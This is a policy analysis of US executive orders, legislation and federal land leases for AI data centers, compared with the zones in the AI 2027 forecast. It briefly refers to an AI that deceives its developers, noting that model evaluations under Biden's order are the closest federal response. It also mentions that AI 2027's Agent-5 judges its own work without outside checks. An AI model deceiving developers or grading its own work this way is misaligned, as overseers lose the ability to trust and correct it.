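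An executive order directs federal agencies on how to use powers Congress has already given them. It can't cancel a statute, so neither president could have used one to create a zone like those in AI 2027.

### Biden's conditions for federal land

Biden's order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites, if possible, for frontier AI data centers, which could train models at or near the state of the art. The departments had until June 30, 2025, to choose the companies that could apply for leases. Builders would aim to start construction by the beginning of 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

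Some of the speed would have come from site selection. The departments had to favor land near high-voltage lines and away from protected waters, in places with fairly clean air, where building would do little harm to endangered species. Such sites need fewer permits. For example, a builder who doesn't fill any wetlands doesn't need a wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers.

The power condition was probably the most demanding. A company had to secure enough new clean generation to match its electricity use hour by hour, from plants that could deliver power to the site. Matching annual totals is much easier, because a company can buy enough solar power to cover the year's use and still run on gas at night. Clean generation included nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar plants, along with fossil fuel plants that capture at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide.

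Companies would also pay all the costs, including the market value of the land, the agencies' environmental reviews, new transmission lines and the eventual dismantling of the site. They would have to follow government standards for protecting their buildings, networks and model weights, and report who was investing in the project. The departments could limit the role of any investor they considered a security risk.

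Each company would also sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to evaluate the models on the site for national security and other serious risks. This is the closest either order comes to addressing an AI that deceives its developers. But the order didn't require a company to stop using a model that did badly in the evaluation.

The labor standards were weaker than the other conditions. The departments had to consider whether bidders planned to pay prevailing wages, hire registered apprentices and sign a project labor agreement, which is a contract with unions that sets the terms of a construction project before hiring begins. These plans were one of 16 selection criteria, so a bidder with a poor labor plan could still win on the others. The lease terms listed in the order included no labor standard, although ordinary labor law would have applied.

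The departments could also leave out a lease term if they found it inconsistent with national security or the public interest. The conditions applied only to companies that leased federal land, not to those building on private land.

Biden's order already sought faster permits, with a goal of issuing every construction permit for the federal sites by the end of 2025. It called for the Defense Department to carry out one broad environmental review of AI data centers, which later reviews of individual sites could reuse. Consultations on endangered species were to finish within 90 days where feasible, and agencies had 120 days to propose new categorical exclusions. Fist and Datta at IFP thought these measures didn't go far enough, but Trump inherited much of the approach to speeding up permits.

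### Which projects qualify under Trump's order

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. It also applies to "covered components", which include transmission lines, gas pipelines, turbines, coal and nuclear equipment, semiconductors and networking gear, and to the factories that make them. The list of energy equipment emphasizes plants that can run at any hour and does not mention wind turbines or solar panels.

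A data center or component project becomes a Qualifying Project if it meets any one of four tests:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as determined by the Commerce Secretary.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.
- It "protects national security".
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The two numerical thresholds do little to limit which data centers qualify, because any facility that meets the order's definition of a data center project already needs more than 100 megawatts. They matter more for suppliers. A $600 million turbine factory would qualify on spending alone, while a $50 million transformer plant with modest power needs would have to qualify on national security grounds or be designated by a secretary.

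The order doesn't define "protects national security" or set a standard of evidence for it. It also names no official to decide whether a project meets that test, whereas the Commerce Secretary determines whether a project meets the spending threshold. But any of four secretaries can designate a project without giving a reason, so a stricter security test would probably have excluded few projects.

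For now the loose definition does limited harm, because a Qualifying Project must still obey every statute that would otherwise apply. The definition would matter much more if Congress or a president later attached a waiver to the same category. A supplier could then be exempt from a law because an unnamed official thought its transformers protected national security.

### How the order speeds up reviews

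The order covers NEPA in the most detail. Agencies had ten days to list existing categorical exclusions that could help Qualifying Projects. The White House environmental council would then work with them on new exclusions for actions that normally have no significant effect on the environment. The order lets each agency rely on "any sufficient basis" for that finding and decide what is sufficient.

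The order also makes federal funding less likely to trigger NEPA. The law already excludes loans and grants when the agency has little control over how the recipient uses them. Under the order, agencies presume they lack that control if federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost. For a $2 billion data center, the presumption would apply to a $900 million federal loan but not to a $1.1 billion one.

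This presumption is the closest the order comes to an exemption, and it may be vulnerable in court because an agency's share of the cost is a poor measure of its control. A department that lends 20 percent might insist on approving the design, while one that lends 60 percent might not. The presumption also covers only funding, so NEPA could still apply if the data center leased federal land or needed a Corps permit. Fist and Datta had looked to the Defense Production Act for a way to lend without NEPA review, and the presumption achieves some of this without emergency powers.

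Under FAST-41, the permitting council's director can list a Qualifying Project on the Permitting Dashboard, with a review schedule, within 30 days of an agency proposing it. The director then moves eligible projects into the full program. The council may look for another legal way to include projects that don't meet the usual criteria.

The order tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change its regulations under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other pollution laws to speed up permits on both federal and private land, but it sets no deadline. A builder needs an air permit before starting construction, so much depends on what counts as starting. If the EPA let a company build a data center's shell while waiting for approval of its gas turbines, the company might save months with the turbines still subject to the same pollution limits. But officials might find it harder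 to refuse the turbine permit once the building was half finished.

The EPA must also identify contaminated industrial land that data centers could reuse. This seems to be one of the order's better ideas, because these sites often already have power lines and roads, and building there spares undeveloped land. However, cleanup can take a long time.

The order gave the Army 180 days, until January 19, 2026, to consider whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit for work in wetlands. The Army Corps of Engineers issues each nationwide permit in advance for a type of activity, so a builder who stays within its limits doesn't have to apply for an individual permit.

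Endangered species consultations change in a similar way. Federal agencies would consult the wildlife services once about the construction work common to Qualifying Projects over the next ten years. This could avoid a lot of repetition, since much of the work, such as grading land and laying cable, is the same everywhere. But wildlife officials would have to judge the effects before they knew what each company planned to build.

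Finally, the Interior and Energy departments would offer companies sites on their land, and the Defense Department would lease land on military bases through competition. The departments would choose the sites later.

| | Order 14141 (Biden) | Order 14318 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Keep powerful AI from adversaries, avoid dependence on other countries, stay ahead of competitors "racing to take the lead" | Lead in technologies essential to national security, prosperity and science |
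| Land | Defense and Energy sites for frontier data centers, Interior sites for clean power | Interior, Energy and Defense sites for data centers and their suppliers |
| Environment | New clean power matched hourly, sites chosen to limit harm, faster reviews | No clean power duty, more categorical exclusions, looser NEPA rules for federal aid, changes to air and water rules |
| Labor | One of 16 criteria for choosing winners | No labor standards and no labor waiver |
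| Security duties | Security standards, checks on investors, evaluations of AI models | None in general, though leases on bases are subject to military security needs |
| Money | Companies pay all costs | Loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements for Qualifying Projects |

As the last row shows, Biden's order gave companies access to land and charged them for it, while Trump's offers land and financial help and requires little in return. IFP's Special Compute Zones would have combined fast permitting like Trump's with security requirements much like Biden's.

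But Trump's order is still very different from the zones in AI 2027. It doesn't suspend any statute, and agencies have to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". It applies across the country, and people would still plan the factories it covers. It doesn't name China, and none of its provisions depends on what a rival is doing.

### The race in the AI Action Plan

On the day Trump signed Executive Order 14318, his administration also released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its introduction declares that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and compares this to the space race. The plan promises to "reject radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape" and sums up its approach to infrastructure as "Build, Baby, Build!"

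Trump said that day that the United States would "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", according to CIO Dive. His AI adviser, David Sacks, told reporters that the administration wanted to win a global competition. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), also promises to "outpace global competitors". The race argument therefore appears mostly in the documents and speeches around the order, while the order itself relies on powers that agencies would have anyway.

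In the AI Action Plan, the phrase "red tape" covers two kinds of rules. The section "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" is about rules on AI itself. It directs agencies to revise or repeal regulations that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws before giving it certain federal money. A later chapter on infrastructure covers the rules on building data centers. A company could get relief from one kind of rule and still face all of the other.

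The infrastructure chapter of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, mentions China, which the order does not. It says US energy capacity has hardly grown in about fifty years, while China has "rapidly built out their grid", and that environmental permits and other regulations make it "almost impossible" to build fast enough.

The evidence about China's grid supports building more power plants, but it doesn't show that permits have held them back. Many of the plan's grid proposals have little to do with permits. They include keeping old plants open, using backup generators during peak demand, and upgrading existing power lines to carry more electricity.

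The plan's permitting proposals resemble the order's. Agencies would create and share categorical exclusions, open federal land and list every eligible data center under FAST-41. The plan would go further on wetlands. The government would explore a nationwide permit for data centers, with limits high enough for a modern AI site and no requirement to notify the Corps before construction. The Corps might then not find out that a builder had exceeded those limits until the wetland was gone.

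The plan recommends worker training and does not propose relaxing wage or safety law. The government would identify the occupations that data centers need most, such as electricians and heating and cooling technicians, and write voluntary national standards for their skills. Employers would help design the courses, and the Labor Department would expand apprenticeships. The plan also proposes retraining people who lose their jobs to AI.

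The Trump administration says AI will help Americans by "complementing their work—not replacing it". AI 2027 instead forecasts that an AI will direct construction workers through cameras until robots replace them. The training programs could be useful either way, but apprenticeships often take years, and someone who started one when the zones opened would probably finish after the robots had arrived.

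The AI Action Plan pays much less attention to robots. It recommends investing in new manufacturing technology, including through the Defense Production Act, and asks the Commerce Department to identify supply problems for American makers of robots and drones. It proposes no special sites or lighter rules for robot factories.

### What the agencies did next

The AI Action Plan makes recommendations, and agencies must act on most of the order's instructions before anything changes for builders. In September 2025 the White House released a new three-part plan, which Bloomberg Government's *White House Rolls Out New Action Plan to Speed AI Development* (2025) describes. It included steps to streamline environmental reviews for data centers, speed up permits, and use more AI in government work. Officials met the same day with executives from AI and data center companies that stood to benefit,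 including Oracle.

The September plan also included reconsidering the rules that restrict chemicals used to make semiconductors. Loosening those rules would do more than speed up paperwork, because a factory allowed to use a restricted chemical would face lighter requirements for as long as it operates. The change would also apply to every chip factory, regardless of location.

The White House council's April 2026 guidance on sharing categorical exclusions makes the order's NEPA instructions easier to carry out, but each exclusion still has to fit the work. For example, an exclusion that one agency wrote for burying fiber-optic cable can't cover a gas plant.

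The Corps does not seem to have created a separate permit for data centers. NRDC, an environmental group, reports in *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* that in late 2026 many were using Nationwide Permit 39, which covers commercial and industrial developments in general, and that builders who exceeded the permit's limit of half an acre of streams and wetlands had to apply for an individual permit.

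Data center development on federal land has already led to a lawsuit. NRDC says that the administration was considering more than 35 data centers on public land, and that a judge halted one in Nevada after officials tried to fast-track it. The order couldn't protect the project because it can't override NEPA, so an agency that moves too fast can lose more time in court than it saved.

### AI tools for environmental reviews

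The AI Action Plan proposes that more agencies join PermitAI, an Energy Department project that applies AI to environmental reviews. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, superintelligent AIs similarly help with drug approvals.

Software of this kind might help most at understaffed agencies. *‘Permitting Reform’ Is a Giveaway to Data Centers and Fossil Fuels*, a Common Dreams article opposing permitting reform, cites studies that attribute NEPA delays mainly to staff shortages and poor communication between agencies and developers. If the studies are right, software that drafts sections of a review or sorts public comments could save time without weakening any protection. It wouldn't speed up field surveys, since counting the birds on a site may require waiting for the breeding season.

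The tools could make reviews worse, though. An agency might meet its deadline with a long document that nobody has read closely and that misses an important fact, such as an aquifer the neighbors depend on. An AI company would also have an interest in the outcome if its model assessed data centers for AI companies. Agencies could reduce these risks by publishing which parts of a review the software wrote and by having a named official check the conclusions.

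### Congress changes the rules

The largest legal change came from Congress. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which changes permitting requirements in four environmental statutes, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). Its supporters included industry groups, the AFL-CIO and other unions, according to the Associated Press story *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (MPR News, 2026).

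MPR News reports that the act tightens deadlines for agency reviews and generally requires opponents to challenge an approval within 150 days. It also exempts projects with limited federal involvement from NEPA. Congress wrote this exemption, so unlike the 50 percent presumption, it doesn't depend on how a president interprets the old law.

According to NRDC's analysis of the Senate text, the act lets builders fill up to two acres of streams and wetlands without an individual permit, four times the previous limit. That may still be too little for a large campus, and it is less than the AI Action Plan's idea of a permit scaled to a modern data center.

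The measures therefore stood at different stages at the end of 2026:

| Measure | Where it comes from | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NEPA exclusion where federal involvement is limited | Act of Congress | Law |
| Two-acre wetlands limit and 150-day limit on lawsuits | Act of Congress | Law |
| 50 percent presumption for federal aid | Order 14318 | Instruction to agencies, which courts need not accept |
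| One species consultation for many sites | Order 14318 | Instruction to agencies |
| Faster air and water rules | Order 14318 | Instruction to the EPA, which has to make each change separately |
| Wetlands permit for data centers that requires no notice | AI Action Plan | Proposal |
| PermitAI at more agencies | AI Action Plan | Proposal |
| Ban on data centers on public land | Senate amendment | Blocked |

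The act's limits on the courts may matter more than its deadlines. According to NRDC, judges can no longer pause construction on public land while an agency completes a required review, even if the agency had skipped the review completely. NRDC opposed the act and may be giving it the harshest interpretation, but other coverage confirms that the act restricts legal challenges.

If NRDC is right, the agency must still carry out the review, so the project isn't formally exempt. But a company could finish building while a court considered the case. A review completed afterwards could hardly change the building's location, so the effect on people living nearby would be close to that of a waiver.

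Other parts of the act reduce the power of states and future presidents. NRDC and writers in Common Dreams both criticize a section that restricts how states and tribes can use their own water quality standards to set conditions on federally permitted projects. *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*, from CBS News, describes critics who say future administrations can't revoke permits that earlier presidents approved. This would protect a wind farm as much as a gas pipeline, but it would also make a hasty approval difficult to undo.

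The act is stricter than Trump's order in one respect, as it now requires data centers to pay for the new power plants and transmission lines they need. Biden had imposed a similar requirement, but only on companies leasing federal land. Common Dreams objects that this won't fully protect households, because data centers that burn gas also raise its price for everyone else.

Voter anger over data centers and electricity prices had a lot to do with that provision. It helped Democrats win control of both chambers of Congress in November, and the act passed in the weeks before the new members took office. The Senate approved the act 62 to 33, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*. Oregon's two senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, wanted a vote on banning data centers from public land, but Republicans blocked it. The House, which had passed a narrower bill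 in 2025, probably the SPEED Act, then approved the Senate's version 249 to 176.

The act's supporters argued mostly about electricity bills, though House Speaker Mike Johnson also connected it to competition with China. The White House promised faster permits, lower costs and more jobs in the heading of its fact sheet, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Unlike the zones in AI 2027, the act lightened environmental rules nationwide, with support from both parties. The promise of cheaper electricity seems to have persuaded more lawmakers than the race with China did.

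Jared Huffman, the top Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called the act "the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history". Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator who helped write it, promised strict oversight of how the administration carries it out. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump could veto any change to the act, and permits that agencies issue in the meantime would probably survive a repeal.

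## Data centers on Energy Department sites and military bases

The federal government can offer land as well as change rules, and a site it owns already has the boundary that a special economic zone needs. The Energy Department still owns large tracts that it or its predecessors used to make nuclear weapons, and several have spare land, water and high-capacity transmission lines. Trump's Executive Order 14318 told the department to offer sites to companies, but the department had started looking for sites more than three months earlier.

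### From sixteen sites to four

In April 2025 the Department of Energy asked companies how they might use its land for AI data centers and power plants. In its *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information*, the department named 16 candidate sites and emphasized that they already had energy infrastructure. Officials hoped construction would start by the end of 2025 and the first data centers would be running by the end of 2027.

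On July 24, the day after Trump signed his order, the Energy Department chose four of the 16 sites: a closed uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky; the Savannah River nuclear weapons complex in South Carolina; the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee; and Idaho National Laboratory. The department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) said the department would now invite private partners. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the plan the "next Manhattan Project", according to BIC Magazine's *Department of Energy announces plan for AI data center*. Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants* reported that the department might choose developers for each site by the end of the year. The department does not appear to have announced a developer for any of the four by then.

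The first site was Idaho National Laboratory, a nuclear research center on 890 square miles of high desert. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) reports that officials identified about 44,000 acres there for AI projects, while *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, puts the area on offer at up to 100,000 acres. The land includes the tract once meant for NuScale's small nuclear reactors, according to RadWaste & Materials Monitor. The Utah utilities dropped that project when its power became too expensive.

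*DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the lease terms. A developer would get six to 18 months to arrange permits and financing, one to two years to build, and at least ten years to operate, with renewals possible. It would then have to dismantle the project and restore the land. Rent would be mostly cash. The department would contribute no money, but the developer could apply separately for a federal loan.

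The Idaho offer included little more than land. Tenants could not use the department's electricity network or its federal water rights, Hogan Lovells notes, and had to arrange their own fiber connections. They had to buy Idaho water rights on the open market. A developer might reasonably have preferred a private site that already had water and a power line.

The department planned to choose Idaho developers by December 19, 2025, but it seems not to have selected any. A year later it picked possible hosts in Utah, Oklahoma and Tennessee for a separate program of nuclear campuses, which may also include data centers. It did not pick Idaho, though the state's officials were still in talks, according to *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (Erblat and Merzbach, 2026).

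The Energy Department sought data center proposals at Oak Ridge for a 95-acre parcel near the national laboratory and 150 acres at a former uranium enrichment complex, 83 of them inside the Manhattan Project National Historical Park. It received proposals before the December 2025 deadline, but by August 2026 it was turning them down for now to concentrate on leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio, a spokesman told Pounds (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). He gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

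Savannah River has a developer but had no lease when the department last reported on it. The department's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, asked for proposals on September 30, 2025, according to Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power*. In July 2026 it chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases. The agency's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) describes a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, which would start with natural gas and move to nuclear power. The agency stressed that the selection was not a final award and that every permit still applied. DC BLOX, a data center company in Amentum's consortium, would work on the digital infrastructure.

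The largest project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant that was not among the four sites the department chose in July 2025. In March 2026 the department announced a partnership there with American Electric Power and a consortium led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* describes a planned 10-gigawatt data center with 9.2 gigawatts of new gas generation. Japan would put $33.3 billion into the gas plants under a trade and investment agreement with the United States. Aschenbrenner thought the largest cluster would need 10 gigawatts by 2028.

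| Site | Owner | Developer | Planned data center | Main power source | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | Energy Department | None announced | Open | Nuclear and geothermal preferred | Selection planned for December 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Energy Department | None | Open | Open | Proposals turned down for now |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Energy Department | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Gas and batteries | Developer chosen, lease being completed |
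| Savannah River, South Carolina | Energy Department | Amentum | 1 GW | Gas, then nuclear | Lease under negotiation |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Energy Department | SoftBank consortium | 10 GW | Gas | Lease being completed |
| Rhea, near Boise, Idaho | Interior Department | Rhea Data | 0.6 GW | Gas, perhaps solar | Awaiting environmental review |
| Falcon, southern Idaho | Interior Department | Copia Digital | Not given | Not given | Pre-application talks |

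### Paducah, from uranium to computing

Paducah's plans are more detailed than those for the other three sites chosen in 2025. The government built the Paducah plant in the 1950s for national defense and later used it to make fuel for power stations. It closed in 2013. The Energy Department still owns the roughly 3,550-acre site, and Brookfield, a New York investment firm, would lease about 600 acres of it, according to WKMS's *$100B data center, gas-fired power plant to be developed around Paducah* (2026).

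The Department of Energy asked for offers in November 2025 and announced the winners eight months later. Its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) put the private investment at more than $100 billion. Brookfield expects to spend about 30 percent of that on the data center and its power equipment, and the rest on servers, chips and other hardware. In July, Brookfield was still looking for companies to use the space, according to WTOP's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026). The first parts could open in 2028. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, while the partners expect 2032.

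NextEra, a large power company, would build and own 2 gigawatts of gas generation and 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. One local cooperative would sell the power wholesale, and another would deliver it to the campus. In a joint statement quoted by Rigzone, the partners promised up to 4.6 gigawatts of "dedicated generation resources" for the campus at no cost to other customers.

That total counts the batteries as generation, but batteries only store power produced elsewhere. The gas plant would exceed the campus's full demand by only 0.2 gigawatts, or about 11 percent, and shutting down a large turbine for repairs could eliminate that margin. The department says surplus power will go to the regional grid and help lower bills. The surplus will be large if the campus usually runs well below full load, which is possible, especially in its first years.

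Kentucky's Public Service Commission must approve the power agreement, so a state regulator can still delay a project that the federal government wants on its own land. The commission could ask who would pay for the gas plant if Brookfield failed to find enough tenants, because a promise to build dedicated power protects other customers only if someone is bound to pay for it even when the data center is empty.

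The department announced no figure for the rent. It gets a new use for land that few others would want, and Wright promised the area more tax revenue. The partners expect 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, a ratio of about 13 to 1, which is slightly higher than in the 2017 industry estimates that Goetzel cites. The department will still pay to clean up the old plant, which it has projected will take until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, partly to treat a large plume of contaminated groundwater. Brookfield would therefore build and operate beside the cleanup for more than three decades.

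Most of the usual reviews still apply, including NEPA review unless an exclusion or the December 2026 act exempts the lease from it. The department said it would use categorical exclusions freely at its Idaho site, and it could argue for one at Paducah because much of the land has already been disturbed. A new 2-gigawatt gas plant, the largest in Kentucky, would make that argument harder. But the department's plans place the plant "at or near" the campus, and if NextEra built it on private land next door, the federal lease might not bring the plant under federal review. NextEra would need a state air permit for the turbines in either place.

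Estimates of the project's water use depend on whether officials count the gas plant. Wright said the data center would use about as much water as a McDonald's restaurant, because its cooling system recirculates the same fluid. The department's fact sheet puts the data center and the gas plant together at just under five million gallons a day from the Ohio River. Both figures can be right if the gas plant uses nearly all of that water, but local people will care about the total.

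*Republicans are applauding a massive Kentucky data center project* (James, 2026) reports that the governor, Andy Beshear, a Democrat, said he had not been kept informed. Governor Cooper made a similar complaint about Oak Ridge in 1942, but Kentucky, unlike Tennessee then, has its utility commission to represent it. Andy Barr, the Republican congressman who lobbied Wright for the project, said the state and local officials he had spoken to strongly supported it. A new local group, Protect McCracken County, has raised questions about the project.

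Paducah seems to have met less resistance so far than sites on open land. It has long been an industrial site, and it attracts other nuclear work. One company plans a $1.5 billion uranium enrichment plant on the department's land, and another plans one on adjacent land.

### Bases and public rangeland

In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases for AI data centers, with leases of up to 50 years. The bases were Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey and Robins in Georgia. The Army has also looked for developers to build on its posts. Developers would finance and build the projects, and the military would remain the landlord.

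The main statute on such leases requires a company to pay at least fair market value, in cash or in services, and at least half of the cash goes to the base that provided the land. A company could pay partly by supplying electricity, which would appeal to a commander worried about losing power from the public grid. The law lets the Energy Department accept less than market value at some of its closed facilities if that serves the public interest.

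The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management (BLM) manages mostly open land, where companies propose their own sites. Boise State Public Radio's *4 million square foot data center proposed on public land near Boise* (September 2026) reported that 12 data centers might be built on public land, far more than previously known. NRDC later counted more than 35 under consideration.

One of the 12 is the Rhea project, southeast of Boise, Idaho. Rhea Data, owned by the Nevada company Arevia, wants to build 600 megawatts of computing on about 3,700 acres, according to Idaho News 6's *Thousands of acres of public land south of Boise eyed*. The project would have a gas plant on site and might also use power from a proposed solar farm near Twin Falls. The site is near Blacks Creek Reservoir, a former dumping ground that volunteers and government agencies spent six years cleaning up for birds.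 Boise's mayor, Lauren McLean, responded that "public lands should stay in public hands". The Sierra Club's Idaho director doubts that the region has enough electricity or water.

Rhea is far from construction. BLM expected to publish its formal notice around the end of 2026, take public comments, and then carry out the environmental review. The Falcon project, on about 3,000 acres farther east, is at an earlier stage. BLM said Falcon's formal notice was at least a year away, according to Idaho News 6's *Data center eyed for Jerome, Lincoln desert where Lava Ridge stalled*.

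Falcon's developer chose the area for its transmission hub. The hub had already attracted a large wind farm project, which stalled after strong local opposition. Ben Crouch, a commissioner in Jerome County, expects the coalition that fought the wind farm to fight the data center too. He says the county lacks the water and electricity for it. Rebecca Wood, a commissioner in neighboring Lincoln County, told Idaho News 6 that counties can only advise and that the decision will depend on the governor, the senators and their influence with the White House. She still thinks it is worthwhile for a county to become a cooperating agency, a formal role that lets it help shape the environmental review.

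### What federal ownership changes in law

Local zoning is the clearest difference. A county can't ordinarily enforce its zoning code against the federal government, and a company that leases federal land usually gets much of the same protection, though its limits are less clear. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a private mine in a national forest. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the state could not use its land-use plans to forbid the mine. A state could therefore probably limit pollution from a data center on federal land, but might not be able to use land-use rules to block it.

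The two counties around Oak Ridge have both adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, Pounds reports, but the moratoriums do not apply inside the city because it has its own zoning ordinances. This exemption does not depend on federal ownership, so it would also cover a private developer building on private land in the city.

States can generally tax a private tenant's buildings and equipment on federal land, and the statute on military leases allows state and local governments to tax the tenant's interest in the land. They can't tax the federal government's land itself, so the county receives no ordinary property tax on it, although it may get other payments. At Paducah, where Brookfield expects about $70 billion of the investment to go on equipment, the land would be a small part of the tax base anyway. When the Energy Department listed its Idaho site in 2025, it praised the state's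 tax structure, which it would have had no reason to do if tenants on federal land were exempt from state taxes.

Some military bases are federal enclaves, where the state has handed full authority to the federal government. State laws passed after the handover generally don't apply there unless Congress allows them, so a developer on such a base might be exempt from a new state law on data centers that binds its competitors elsewhere in the state. But Congress has allowed many state laws to apply in enclaves, including income and sales taxes and most pollution law.

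Federal ownership also gives the government control over who enters. On a nuclear site or a military base, officials can search vehicles, turn visitors away and prosecute trespassers under federal law. That would make it harder to steal equipment or plant a device, but it does little to stop remote hacking. Being on federal land also doesn't oblige a tenant to protect its model weights. IFP wanted written security requirements for tenants, but the department's announcements for Paducah and Savannah River include none beyond the usual reviews.

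The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act still apply to federal facilities and their private tenants. The Endangered Species Act may apply more fully there than on private land, because the lease itself requires consultation.

A data center on federal land that connects to the public grid needs the same studies, lines and contracts as one on private land. Dailyfly's *Federal Land in Idaho Considered for AI Data Center Project* reports the objection that such sites can make the grid less reliable and raise other customers' bills. It cites an analysis by the Frontier Group, a research organization, which found that growing demand had delayed, or might delay, the closure of at least 17 fossil fuel generating units. Data centers were among the main causes. An on-site power plant reduces the problem if it is big enough and finished in time.

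The prevailing-wage rule for federal construction contracts may not cover a data center that a company builds with its own money on leased federal land. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that it did not cover a private development on land leased from the District of Columbia. Unless a lease or a federal loan requires prevailing wages, construction workers on a federal site may therefore have the same wage protection as workers on any private project. Minimum wage and safety laws still cover them.

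So far, using federal land has not sped up projects much. The department took nearly 16 months to get from its first request for information to a developer at Paducah. It spent that time narrowing the list of sites, writing the solicitation and comparing offers. The government's rules for choosing tenants fairly take time, whereas a private landowner can sign a lease as soon as the parties agree. Federal ownership can still save time later, at a site with transmission lines and no hostile zoning board.

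### The Genesis Mission

In the forecasts, an AI runs the work inside the zones, which no data center lease provides for. The closest federal program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project and directs the Energy Secretary to connect the department's supercomputers, scientific data and national laboratories in a single platform. Researchers would use the platform to train AI models on scientific data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

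The order gave the energy secretary 240 days, until about July 2026, to review which laboratories have robotic equipment or production facilities capable of "AI-directed experimentation and manufacturing", a phrase close to the language of the forecasts. It also gave the department 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific challenge from a list that officials draw up. The president's science adviser and the secretary set the priorities.

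The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the department funds, is an example of AI direction in practice. It makes inorganic powders. Software proposes a recipe for a target compound, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and an X-ray instrument checks the product. If the recipe fails, the software tries another. In 2023 its developers reported that the lab had run for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, argued that the automated analysis had misread the X-ray data and that the developers had not shown that the lab had made anything new.

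The software at A-Lab directed real experiments, but within narrow limits. People chose the 58 targets, built the equipment and decided what counted as success. The same automated system did the work and judged it, much like Agent-5 in AI 2027. The dispute over the X-ray data shows the weakness of this arrangement, which would matter more in a factory.

Genesis does not exempt its laboratories from environmental or safety law, and it adds requirements for cybersecurity and for vetting outside users. Genesis could eventually share sites with the commercial data centers. Idaho's applicants, for example, could offer the department computing power as part of a deal. But the tenant would be renting land to run its own business while a national laboratory did research next door.

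### How the sites compare with the forecast zones

The sites' stated purpose is their closest match to the scenarios. Announcing the Paducah site, Barr said that a place that had helped America win the Cold War "will now help America win the AI race", and Wright used almost the same words. The department's actions fit the race argument less well. It turned down every proposal at Oak Ridge, at least for now, to concentrate on two other sites. If the government expected the first country with enough data centers to gain a decisive advantage, it would probably have found the staff to negotiate a third lease, unless the proposals were poor. Officials also justify the sites by jobs, cheaper electricity and the reuse of contaminated land, which would still be reasons to build if China stopped competing.

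Companies plan to build a much narrower range of facilities than the forecasts describe. AI 2027's zones mostly make equipment for more factories, so they can grow from their own output. The Paducah campus will make neither chips nor turbines, although Brookfield's chief executive called it a "factory". About 70 percent of the money will buy equipment from elsewhere, so the campus can grow only as fast as outside suppliers deliver. That may change a little, because the initiative behind Paducah also covers advanced manufacturing, and the uranium plants next door would supply fuel for power stations. No Energy Department announcement for these sites mentions robot factories.

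Paducah has no central planner. The department chooses the tenant, Brookfield runs the campus, NextEra owns the power plant, two cooperatives handle the electricity, and the state commission can reject their contract. Any of them can slow the others down. The forecasters would say that an AI planner removes this kind of delay. Some of the delay is waste, but some of it protects people who have no part in the negotiations, as when a commission asks whether households will end up paying for a data center's turbines.

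Federal sites differ least from the surrounding land in their rules. At Paducah, a company may avoid county zoning and gain better physical security, but it must meet nearly the same air, water and worker safety requirements as it would a mile away. By UNCTAD's definition, the site is closer to an industrial park than to a special economic zone. AI 2027 describes zones where red tape is waived, while AI 2040: Plan A describes zones with stricter rules.

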